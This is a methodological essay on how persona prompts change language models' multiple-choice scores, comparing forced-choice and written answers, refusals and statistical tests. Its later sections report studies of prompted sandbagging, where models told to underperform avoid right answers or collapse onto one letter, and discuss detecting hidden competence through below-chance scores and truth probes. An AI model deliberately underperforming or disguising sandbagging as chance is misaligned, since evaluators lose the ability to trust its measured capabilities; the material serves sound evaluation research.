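*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) provides the early direct evidence. The researchers tested Vicuna-13B, a 2023 open-weight chat model, on all 57 MMLU subjects. After each question and its options, the prompt asked something like "If you were a high school computer science expert, which answer would you choose?" They read the model's forced-choice answers from first-token probabilities.

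For each subject they compared three groups of expert identities. For a computer science question, for example, they told the model to be a computer science expert, an expert in another science or technology subject, or an outsider such as a law or history expert. The expert in the subject scored highest, followed by the experts in neighbouring subjects and then the outsiders. This order held in all four of MMLU's broad fields, with scores averaged over six wordings of the persona phrase. Refusals can't have produced it, so the identity must have changed which letter was most probable on some questions.

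One possible explanation is that the expert's title hints at the question's subject. Salewski and colleagues also ran the test with MMLU's official prompt, which names the subject whatever the persona. Accuracy rose, as it would if the hint helped, but the three groups stayed in the same order, so the hint is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The order was less clear in subjects where Vicuna scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give, such as high-school macroeconomics. If an exam is too hard, the identity may make no difference under forced choice because the model didn't know the answers to begin with.

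As Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out, the experiment had no run without a persona, so it can't show whether the expert personas raised scores or the outsider personas lowered them. The nearest substitute is a set of neutral personas such as "student" and "average person". In three subjects that the paper uses as examples, even Vicuna's outsiders scored higher than its neutral personas. ChatGPT's neutral personas did about as well as the neighbouring experts and better than the outsiders. Experts could therefore rank above outsiders mostly because the experts gained in Vicuna, and partly because the outsiders lost in ChatGPT.

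The paper doesn't report option mass either, and Vicuna had no answer prefix. The natural reply to a question that begins "If you were" begins "If I were", so the option letters may have had little probability. That would make individual answers less reliable, but random errors wouldn't put the groups in the same order in all four fields.

ChatGPT didn't provide token probabilities, so Salewski and colleagues added "Answer: The answer is option" to the prompt and took the first token it generated. If that wasn't one of the four letters, they asked again, up to ten times. In the science and humanities subjects, they discarded 178 of about 250,000 questions (0.07%). This is effectively a forced choice, and because of the retries, the discard rate doesn't show how often ChatGPT's first reply was something else. On average, the three groups ranked in the same order as with Vicuna.

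### Race, gender and age

In a smaller test, Salewski and colleagues added "black", "white", "male" or "female" to the expert personas. The supplement plots the scores and describes only which were higher or lower. Vicuna and ChatGPT both scored lower with any of the four labels than with none. Vicuna scored lower as a black expert than as a white expert, especially outside the expert's own subject, and higher as a female expert than as a male one. ChatGPT's scores were similar for all four labels.

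Since "white" and "male" also lowered the scores, part of the drop probably comes from adding any word to the persona. Only the differences between groups could reflect a stereotype. Vicuna's gap between black and white experts is the kind of result bias auditors look for, and it appeared even though the model couldn't refuse to answer.

The same paper has an experiment in which the identity should matter. Vicuna played a game with two slot machines whose average payouts it didn't know. On each of ten turns, it chose "1" or "2". A program sampled each choice from the probabilities of those two tokens, so the model again couldn't refuse. When told to play people aged 2 to 20, Vicuna won more as the age rose. It also explored less and chose the machine that seemed better more often. Between 20 and 60, age had no significant effect on winnings. The much larger Llama-2-70B also won more as the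 age rose towards 20. A character's supposed immaturity can evidently affect a choice even when the evaluator looks at only two tokens.

### Three studies that scored the text

Most large studies of identity prompts score generated answers, which makes their results hard to compare with Vicuna's. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, including lawyer and mother-in-law, on 2,410 MMLU questions. A later revision covers nine open-weight models. The prompt for most of them included "Reply with only the option number", which suggests that the researchers scored short written replies, though the paper doesn't explain how they read the answers. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with a prompt that had no role, and some reduced it.

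Luz de Araujo and Roth also asked for only a letter and used a program to find it in the reply. A letter counted even if the model expressed doubts first. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched written replies in the same way, but some of their 27 tasks were maths problems with no listed options, so the model could not have been forced to choose between letters.

| Study | What counted as the answer | Size of the identity effect |
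|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Probably a short written reply | Roles from the question's field scored 0.4 points higher than other roles |
| Luz de Araujo and Roth | A letter found in the written reply | 20.77 points between the best and worst identities for GPT-3.5, 4.58 for GPT-4, averaged over three tests |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | An answer found in the written reply | 0.7 points per level of education, 0.2 per step closer to the subject, 0.8 per level of specialisation |

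These numbers differ so much partly because they measure different things. The gap between the best and worst of 162 identities compares two extremes, so it would be about five standard deviations even if the scores varied only by chance. Random variation with a standard deviation of less than one point would be enough to produce GPT-4's gap of 4.58 points. GPT-3.5's gap of 20.77 points would require a standard deviation of about four points, which is harder to explain by chance.

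The average effects agree better. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, an outsider and an expert in the right subject are two steps apart, a difference of 0.4 points, which is also what Zheng and colleagues found. An uneducated person and one with a graduate education are five steps apart, a difference of about 3.5 points. Identity therefore usually changes scores on generated answers by a few points at most, though particular combinations of model, identity and task produce much larger drops.

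A model told to play an expert can score higher than one told to play someone outside the field and still score lower than one given no identity. Luz de Araujo and Roth found this on MMLU as a whole, where the run without a persona ranked first when they averaged across models. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, which scored option probabilities, also found that expert personas did worse than the baseline. It is the most recent evidence here that an identity prompt can change which option gets the highest probability.

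None of the three text-based studies recorded option probabilities, so it is unknown how much of their effects forced choice would have removed. GPT-3.5 scored lowest on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when assigned the identity "person with fascism ideology". Models also refused that identity more often than any other ideology, 10.53% of the time on average. The low score could come from refusals, from playing a character who believes false things, or both.

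### The four-score comparison

To separate these effects, the evaluator needs four scores on the same questions, with and without the identity, by each reading. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions:

| Reading | No identity | Identity prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated answers | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Forced choice | 66 | 62 | 4 |

Under the identity prompt, generated answers lose 25 points and forced-choice answers lose 4, so most of the loss occurs in the written reply. A forced-choice drop of 15 points, to 51, would suggest that the identity was affecting the option probabilities too.

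The score of 66 is the one that people are most likely to leave out. Without it, an evaluator might compare 62 with 70 and blame the identity for eight lost points, although four of them come from the scoring method. Comparing only the two scores under the identity prompt is also misleading. Forced choice scores 17 points higher than the text there, but it scored four points lower at baseline. The identity has therefore changed the gap between the readings by 21 points, which is the difference between the two drops:

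$$(70 - 45) - (66 - 62) = 21$$

Those 21 points may include refusals, replies that the program couldn't read, and wrong answers that the model reached by reasoning in character. A model playing a religious person might favour B at the first token, then write three sentences about how little it knows of Python and settle on D. Forced choice at the first token leaves out that reasoning. The evaluator can count the refusals in the transcripts, and a separate analysis of the refused questions shows how many the model could have answered.

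If the forced-choice score does fall by 15 points, the score alone can't show whether role-play or capability loss caused the drop. Truth probes, which test for signs of the right answer in the model's internal activity, may help distinguish the two. But low option mass may also have made the ranking of the letters unreliable, so the evaluator should first repeat all the forced-choice runs with an answer prefix. If the drop then disappears, the first-token reading probably caused it, although the prefix may also have weakened the role-play.

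A hundred questions are too few to measure a drop of four. Suppose that, under the identity prompt, forced choice gets 10 questions wrong that it got right before, and 6 right that it got wrong before. The standard error of the drop, as a share of $n$ questions, is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{lost} + \text{gained}}}{n}$$

The standard error here is 4 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 12. With 20 lost and 5 gained, the drop is 15 points and the standard error is 5, so there is little doubt that the score really fell. For the smaller drop, 1,000 questions with the same proportions would narrow the range to a loss of about 1.5 to 6.5 points.

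The two drops are also on slightly different scales, because forced choice gives credit for lucky guesses and a written refusal gets nothing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among four options, a forced-choice score of $F$ per cent means that it knows a share of

$$k = \frac{F - 25}{75}$$

If a model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer, a fall in accuracy from 66% to 51% means that the share of answers it knows falls from 55% to 35%, or 20 points instead of 15. Real models don't guess evenly, so this correction is rough, but it shows that forced choice can make an identity's effect look smaller than it is.

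### Which answer the prompt asks for

Salewski and colleagues asked the model which answer the character would choose, so a wrong letter can be a good response. If the question is "Which answer is correct?", the model should give the right answer whatever identity it has been assigned. When a bare exam question follows "You are a lawyer", as in the studies that scored text, the model has to infer whether the user wants the character's answer or the correct one.

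On the Python question, the model should answer differently under the two wordings when it plays a five-year-old, but give the same answer under both when it plays a religious person. A difference for the religious person suggests that the model has added a stereotype.

An evaluator can test whether an identity prompt causes capability loss or role-play by keeping the identity line and changing only the final question, with a separate baseline for each wording. Suppose the forced-choice baseline is 66 with either wording. Under the religious identity, the model scores 51 when asked "Which answer would you choose as a religious person?" and 64 when asked "Which answer is correct?" The identity prompt is in the context both times, so the higher score is evidence against capability loss and fits role-play better. If both scores were 51, the model might have lost the ability, or it might be staying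 in character under both questions. The score of 64 doesn't predict how the model would do in ordinary use, where nobody adds a reminder to be correct.

Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested a similar change with generated answers. They gave 41 personas, including a run with no persona, to five open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. One version of the prompt asked for just the option number, and another added "Consider your persona as you answer." These are averages over all the personas:

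| Model | Errors without the sentence | Errors with it | Unreadable without it | Unreadable with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.5% | 66.8% | 1.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.6% | 50.4% | 23.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 32.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.4% | 27.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The persona sentence made almost no difference to the three larger models. The error rates of the two small ones moved by 5.3 and 7.2 points in opposite directions, but unreadable replies count as errors, and the rates of those moved even further. Among readable replies, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy went from about 39% to 40% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's stayed at about 55%. The persona's apparent effect on ability is therefore mostly a change in how the models formatted their replies, a problem that forced choice would avoid.

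A few identities could still have a real effect that these averages don't show. Most of the 41 personas, such as "an adult" or "a historian", are unlikely to make the model answer as if it knew less, so a large drop for "a disabled person" would barely change the average.

### How large a difference has to be

The main purpose of *Persona Non Grata* was to measure how much scores move when the identity stays the same and only the set-up changes. Guerra-Solano and Li combined four ways of stating the persona, four task prompts and three temperatures, which makes 48 settings. Every model answered about 5,000 questions in each setting as each persona. For persona $p$, they took the average difference in accuracy between pairs of settings:

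$$I_A(p) = \frac{1}{1128} \sum_{i<j} \left| \text{Acc}(p; s_i) - \text{Acc}(p; s_j) \right|$$

Averaging the difference over all 1,128 pairs of the 48 settings, and over all the personas, gives the difference to expect between two reasonable set-ups chosen at random. The last column below is a rough estimate of the difference that about 95% of such pairs would stay under, based on the published standard deviations and assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

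| Model | Average accuracy | Average difference between two settings | Rough 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 16 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 point | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 4 points |

If one study tests Llama-3.1-8B as a religious person and another tests it with a different prompt and no identity, a three-point gap between their results is not evidence that the identity had an effect. A 15-point gap would be hard to attribute to the set-up for that model, but the set-up could explain a gap that large for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average effects of expertise and education in the text-based studies are mostly smaller than the differences the set-up alone could cause, so researchers can detect them only by keeping the format fixed and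 averaging over many questions.

The task prompt usually caused more of the variation than the persona wording did, and temperature usually caused the least. Prompts that asked for an explanation gave some of the least stable results. Evaluators often ask for an explanation when they collect text but only a letter when they read probabilities, so part of the gap between text and probability results may come from the prompt. Using the same prompt for all four scores in the comparison avoids this problem.

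With a shared prompt, any effect of the format that is the same with and without the identity cancels out of the drop, but the effect isn't always the same. Guerra-Solano and Li compared a more stable setting with a less stable one and found that the best and worst personas changed. An evaluator should therefore repeat the four scores with several prompts and report every drop. A forced-choice drop of between 12 and 17 points across five prompts is good evidence that the identity affects the options. Results ranging from a gain of 2 points to a drop of 15 are too inconsistent to be good evidence of this.

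Answers to single questions are much less stable than total scores. Of the questions Qwen2.5-14B got right in at least one of the 48 settings when answering as a given persona, it got only about 47% right in all of them. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was about 22%. If one answer changes from right to wrong after the evaluator adds an identity, the identity may not have caused the change.

These limits all come from answers generated by fairly small models released in 2024. Large current models may vary less. Forced-choice scores could vary more than scores from generated answers, since Wang and colleagues found that rewording a question usually changed option-probability answers more than generated ones. The evaluator can get the safest limit by running the no-identity baseline with each prompt on the model being tested and measuring how much the forced-choice score changes.

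## When a forced answer shows hidden competence

Suppose a model playing a religious person declines the Python question on the grounds that it lacks the expertise, yet B, the right answer, has the highest probability of the four letters. Showing that the refusal hid competence takes a whole set of refused questions, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The evaluator also has to check that the right options didn't score highest through luck, a preference for certain letters or clues in the options themselves.

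### Rescoring the refused questions

In the four-score comparison, forced choice got 66 of 100 invented questions right without the identity. Suppose the transcripts show that under the identity prompt the model refused 32 of the questions and answered the other 68. Here are the forced-choice scores for each group, with two possible outcomes under the identity:

| Questions | No identity | Identity, higher outcome | Identity, lower outcome |
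|---|---|---|---|
| 32 refused | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| 68 answered | 46 | 43 | 43 |
| **All 100** | **66** | **62** | **51** |

A model that guessed would get 8 of the 32 right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{32 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 2.4$$

Guessing would produce 14 or more right answers less than 2% of the time, and 19 or more about four times in 100,000, so luck is not a serious explanation for a score of 19.

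Some of the 19 correct answers are probably still lucky guesses. The correction for even guessing suggests that the model knew about 15 of them, so the chance that it knew any one of the 19 is about 77%. The evaluator can report that the refusals hid competence on roughly 15 questions, but not which 15. Bayram (2026), in *Turkish MMLU Pro*, applies the same correction to an exam in Turkish but presents the result as a reference figure, not as a validated estimate of what the model knows.

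A score of 8 is what guessing would give, so it gives no evidence that the refusals hid knowledge. But 8 is also compatible with a true average as high as 13, which a model would reach by knowing about 7 of the answers and guessing the rest. Narrowing that range requires a larger set of refused questions.

To show that the identity prompt stopped the model from giving right answers it could pick, the evaluator also needs its generated answers to the same 32 questions without the identity. If the model answers most of them correctly in text, the identity caused the loss. If it refuses them without the identity too, as Llama-2-7B did with every MMLU question on moral scenarios, the refusals may still hide competence, but the identity didn't cause them.

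### Why the questions must be the same

The 32 questions are the ones the model refused, so they may be harder than the others. If they were mostly difficult physics questions, the model might get only 10 of them (31%) right under forced choice even without the identity. The same score with the identity would then look like a large drop from the overall baseline of 66%, even though the identity had not changed the score on these questions.

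In Bayram's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasoned before answering on 46.1% of 12,000 questions. It got 64.1% of those right, against 96.2% of the questions it answered without reported reasoning. The gap most likely arose because the model reasoned on the questions it found harder, not because reasoning lowered its score. Bayram warns against drawing a causal conclusion from groups that the model itself selected.

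When both runs use the same questions, the evaluator can count the answers that changed between right and wrong. Bayram did this for 981 questions that GPT-6 Astra answered once with five options and once with ten. The model was right both times on 804 questions, wrong both times on 51, right only with five options on 115, and right only with ten on 11. McNemar's test uses only the last two groups, 126 questions in all. If the number of options made no difference, those questions should split about evenly, and 115 to 11 is far too uneven to be chance.

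In the invented example, a fall from 20 to 8 might be 14 answers lost and 2 gained. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. A fall from 20 to 19 might be 4 lost and 3 gained, which is no evidence of change.

Adding options to reduce lucky guesses can lower scores for the wrong reason, as Bayram's experiment suggests. The five extra options came from other questions in the same subject, and 102 of the 115 lost answers went to one of them. Scores fell 24.4 points on questions with wording such as "which of these is not" and 5.9 points on the rest, which suggests that some of the borrowed options were also correct.

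### Preferences for a letter or position

A model that always chose A would score 14 out of 32 if A were the right answer to 14 questions. Real preferences for a particular letter are milder but can still be large. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models, all since replaced by newer ones. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on MLMU with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Preferences differ between models, and *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some newer models avoided D but did not favour A.

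Zheng and colleagues traced most of this imbalance to the option letters. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option or the last, barely reduced it, but removing them usually reduced it a lot. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly didn't help.

The remedy is to ask each question four times, moving every option along one place each time, so that each option carries each letter once. The evaluator then averages the probabilities by option:

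$$\bar{P}(o) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{r=1}^{4} P(\ell_r(o) \mid c_r)$$

Here $c_r$ is the context with the options in order $r$, and $\ell_r(o)$ is the letter that option $o$ has in that order. A constant preference for A now helps every option equally. Shuffling each question once takes less compute and removes the bias on average over many questions, but individual answers remain unreliable.

The four separate choices are also informative. In the Python question the right option is "aab", and "a ab" is one of the wrong ones:

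| Choice across the four orders | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "aab" every time | The model recognises the right answer |
| "a ab" every time | The model has settled on a wrong answer, through role-play or a real error |
| The same letter every time | A letter or position preference |
| No pattern | Guessing, or only a weak leaning |

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) first determines what a model knows, then looks for knowledge it conceals. A question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly in all four orders of the answer options when it has no reason to hide anything. Random guessing would meet this standard on only one question in 256, so the rule excludes nearly all lucky guesses, but it also discards questions on which the model's knowledge is unreliable.

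The rotations have to be run separately with and without the identity prompt, because an instruction can create a letter preference that the model didn't have before. Zheng and colleagues' PriDe correction also has to be estimated separately, because it relies on a small sample of rotated questions, and a sample from the baseline may not fit the identity run.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

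Forced choice tests whether a model can tell the right option from the wrong ones, which is often easier than coming up with the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored strikingly well on several popular exams after being trained to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. A test-taker can also pick the odd one out or use partial knowledge to eliminate options.

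Comparing 20 with 19 doesn't remove this problem, since clues in the options would help equally with and without the identity. The evaluator can measure their effect by deleting the questions and scoring the options alone under the identity prompt. If the model still gets 13 of the 32 right, the baseline should be 13 rather than 8.

Even that control can be too strict. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice exams, distinguishes models that exploit a superficial clue from models that infer the missing question. It prompts the model to guess the question, and flags an item if the model chose the right option but guessed a different question. If a model reconstructs the question about joining strings from the four options and then answers it, the model has shown some competence in Python.

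In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a wide gap between recognising and producing answers, without using an identity prompt. They asked three open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions without options, such as who wrote a given book, and collected 1,000 answers to each. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. They then added the right answer to the list and scored every candidate using the model's internal activity. On 9% of the questions, the right answer came first although the model had never produced it. A model can evidently distinguish a right answer that it almost never writes, though option probabilities might not have ranked that answer first.

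This matters less on a multiple-choice exam, because the model also sees the options when it writes its reply. If the model gets 19 of the 32 refused questions right under forced choice, its refusals hid an ability to choose the right option. The evaluator has to use open questions to test whether the model could have helped a user who asked the same thing without options.

### Why a low forced-choice score doesn't prove capability loss

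When an evaluator reads the answer letter at the first token, the model cannot write out its reasoning first. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how much worse models do under this restriction. They gave two open-weight models 25 tasks, asking once for just the answer, which took about one token, and once for step-by-step reasoning. Neither prompt assigned an identity.

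| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, answer only | Llama 3.1 8B, with working | Qwen 2.5 7B, answer only | Qwen 2.5 7B, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
| Tracking five objects as people swap them | 16% | 58% | 19% | 84% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 74% | 79% | 70% | 75% |
| Recommending a film | 63% | 53% | 66% | 60% |
| **Average of 25 tasks** | **46%** | **69%** | **52%** | **77%** |

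Qwen was right 84% of the time on the swapping task when it wrote out its working, but only 19% of the time when it gave just an answer, which is about what guessing among five objects would give. An evaluator who saw only the 19% would conclude that the model couldn't do the task. On the film questions, both models did worse when they wrote out their working, so the answer-only score isn't always the lower one.

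*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) helps to identify the questions at risk. It found that most of the benefit of written reasoning on MMLU and MMLU-Pro came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the reply, which usually meant mathematics. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives a likely reason. In mathematical and logical problems, researchers could read the final answer from the model's internal activity only towards the end of the written reasoning, so a first-token score is probably taken before the model has worked out the answer.

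A baseline without the identity can help show whether forced choice is a fair test of the refused questions. Suppose that without the identity the model gets 24 of the 32 refused questions right in text but only 9 by forced choice. Forced choice then misses many answers the model can give in text, so a score of 8 with the identity doesn't show whether the model still knows them. It also helps to score calculations separately from factual questions, since a model playing a religious person may refuse mostly scientific questions that require calculation.

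A fall from 20 to 8 is more informative, because forced choice could detect many of the correct answers at baseline, but it still doesn't prove that the model lost the ability. The model may be role-playing, or the identity may have disrupted its immediate choice without affecting what it can work out in several steps. Asking "Which answer is correct?" helps too, provided the prompt lets the model work through the problem before answering. If the model then gets 20 right in its written answers with the identity still in place, it hasn't lost the ability.

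### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists use forced choice to detect people who fake memory loss or blindness. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who couldn't tell would be wrong half the time, and would have about a 0.1% chance of being wrong ten times in a row. To be wrong that consistently, he had to know which set was worth more.

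The same reasoning applies to a model that plays an ignorant character. By guessing on 100 four-option questions, it would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A score of 14 is about 2.5 standard deviations below that, and guessing would produce 14 or fewer only about 0.5% of the time. Such a score suggests that the model recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. If it avoided a share $a$ of the answers and guessed evenly on the rest, then

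$$25\,(1 - a) = 14$$

and $a$ is about 0.44, or 44 questions. This is hidden competence that produces a very low score.

With few questions, it is hard to show that a score is below chance. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, recommends choosing the number of questions and options so that scores can fall both above and below the range that guessing plausibly produces. With 32 four-option questions, the lower limit is about 3 right answers, since guessing gives 3 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. With 32 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, guessing gives a score of zero 3.4% of the time, so no score is low enough to pass the same test.

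A score at or above chance doesn't rule out avoidance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions. If it answers 20 of those correctly, avoids the right answer on the other 60 and guesses on the 20 it doesn't know, it will average 25 right, which is the chance score. Tests of people have the same problem. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial share of fakers deliberately answer at random, so the test misses them.

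Clinicians can partly get around this with a higher threshold. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which people see 50 drawings and then pick each one out from a pair. Guessing would give a score of about 25, but a score of 45 or less is already suspicious because the task is easier for people with real impairments than fakers expect. Identity prompts have no comparable threshold because nobody has a group of models known to have really lost the ability.

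A model can also score below chance without deliberately avoiding the right answers. Some wrong options are tempting enough to mislead a model that is trying to answer correctly, and a preference for one letter can lower the score if that letter is seldom right. A good baseline score on the same questions makes tempting options an unlikely cause, and rotating the options tests for a letter preference.

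### What models did when told to underperform

Two studies from April 2026 examined how models answer when told to do badly. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether their scores fall below chance. The study used three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and 500 MMLU-Pro questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. The main instruction was to "deliberately underperform", act like a much weaker model and answer with a single letter.

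None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell significantly below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction, and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it, and its average score fell from about 40% to 26%, but largely by choosing particular letters. It answered E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points, even though it was supposed to do badly.

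At least two of the models, Qwen and Phi, could avoid right answers when explicitly told to, but the instruction to "deliberately underperform" didn't make them do it. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Phi scored between 3.0% and 8.4%, and Qwen scored between 2.4% and 5.4% in every subject except law, where it scored 12.0%. Llama stayed above 10% in every subject.

The options had always appeared in the same order, so E and F might have contained attractive wrong answers. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, using the same models and the same 2,000 questions but shifting each question's options by one to nine places. Only Llama complied again, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It answered E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% with the new one, although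 the content of E had changed on every question. With the new order, it was right 72.1% of the time when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

The results for individual questions were less clear. Cacioli had decided in advance to call the behaviour position-based only if Llama kept the same letter on more than half of the questions after the move. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3%, followed the content to its new letter on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%. The share of E answers was also much higher than the 31.8% in the first study, which used the same model and questions, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

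Content still had some influence on Llama's choices. Llama chose E 72.1% of the time when E was right, compared with the roughly 50% expected if content had no effect. If Llama had been avoiding right answers, the figure would have been below 50%.

A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, also by Cacioli in April 2026, compared six instructions on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When told to find the likely right answer and then avoid it, Llama-3-8B chose option I on 99.9% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 87.4%. Both models also always chose option I when given only the answer format and no question. Llama-3-8B scored 9.9% under the avoidance instruction, almost exactly chance, but it had scored 38.4% when answering honestly, so the chance score was not proof of ignorance.

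### What this implies for an ignorant character

An order to underperform is different from an identity. The closest these studies came to testing an ignorant character was a prompt in the first study to answer as a struggling undergraduate, which had almost no effect. Accuracy averaged 42.3% across the three models and four subjects, compared with 42.5% at baseline, though each model answered only about a third of the questions as that character.

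Larger and newer models can be just as unlikely to give wrong answers. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told models to answer reading questions as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11 who "may not always answer correctly". Real pupils in the fourth to sixth grades got 68.7% right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini-3.7-Flash got 98.5%.

More detailed instructions work on some models. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave models a prompt that described a pupil who was weak at maths, listed the pupil's difficulties and asked for realistic mistakes. On 100 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 75.0% to 46.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 99.0% to 74.0%, but OpenAI's o1 stayed at 99.0%. When Claude had to review its first reply and make it fit the pupil better, its score fell to 27.0%.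 In an earlier trial, a one-sentence description of the pupil had changed nothing.

Simulated students often make different mistakes from real ones. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that their most common wrong answer matched real students' on about 31% to 47% of maths questions, only modestly better than chance. The probabilities models assign to answer options aren't much more humanlike. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B gave almost no probability to a wrong option that had fooled many people, and that persona prompts made models' probabilities only slightly more like people's.

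If a current model refuses in character, its forced answers may well be right, because the character often has little influence on which option the model prefers. If they are wrong, the model may be defaulting to one letter, so the evaluator shouldn't assume that it is choosing what the character would believe or deliberately avoiding the right answer. With 32 answers and four letters, each letter should appear about 8 times, so 16 or more answers on one letter would be a clear warning. The studies that found this habit used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Cacioli expects that larger models may avoid answers based on their content instead. Below-chance scores would then become more common and more useful.

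### Which conclusions the patterns allow

Each number in this table is the number of correct forced-choice answers to the 32 refused questions. Guessing would get about 8 right. "Text" means generated answers.

| No identity | With identity | Further result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | The right options win in every order, and the options without the questions score about 8 | The refusals hid competence on about 15 questions |
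| 20 | 19 | The options without the questions also score about 19 | Clues in the options could explain both scores, so hidden competence is unproven |
| 20 | 14 | The letters are evenly spread | The refusals hid competence on about 8 questions, and the identity probably also changed some choices |
| 20 | 8 | One letter has most of the answers | The score is no guide to what the model knows |
| 20 | 8 | With the identity, text is right on about 20 when the prompt asks for the correct answer and allows working | The model has kept the ability, and forced choice missed it |
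| 20 | 8 | Text stays near 8 under the same prompt | Capability loss or persistent role-play; truth probes may help to separate them |
| 20 | 2 | The letters are evenly spread | The model probably recognised right answers and avoided them |
| 9 | 8 | Text without the identity is right on 24 | The questions probably need working, so forced choice can't test them |
| 9 | 8 | Text without the identity is also right on about 9 | There is no sign that the model can answer these questions even without the identity, so the refusals probably hid little |

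## Evidence from internal representations and leaked knowledge

When a model scores low on both generated answers and forced choice, it is hard to tell whether it has lost the capability or is still playing the role, because the identity prompt can affect both measurements. An evaluator who has the model's weights can examine the intermediate values the model computes before its output. With a closed model, the evaluator can look for leaks, in which knowledge the character supposedly lacks still influences what the model writes.

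### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities of the next token. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to tell true statements from false ones. To build one, researchers run the model on statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa", record the activations at the last token of each, and fit a logistic regression:

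$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each of them, $b$ is a constant, and a higher score $s$ means "more likely to be true". Fitting the probe does not change the model. The probe is too simple to store geographical facts, so if it works on cities that were not in its training statements, the information must come from the model.

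A model's activations can contain knowledge that its output does not reveal. Gekhman and colleagues measured how often each scoring method ranked a right answer above a wrong one on factual questions. A probe on the activations beat every method based on token probabilities in all three models, by 14% for Llama-3-8B, 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 40% on average. Token probabilities can therefore miss knowledge even when the model has not been asked to play a character.

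### Playing Darwin without believing him

In June 2026, Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to test whether a model that plays a historical character also comes to represent that character's errors as true. Their 15 personas included ten real people, among them Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on Qwen 3 8B.

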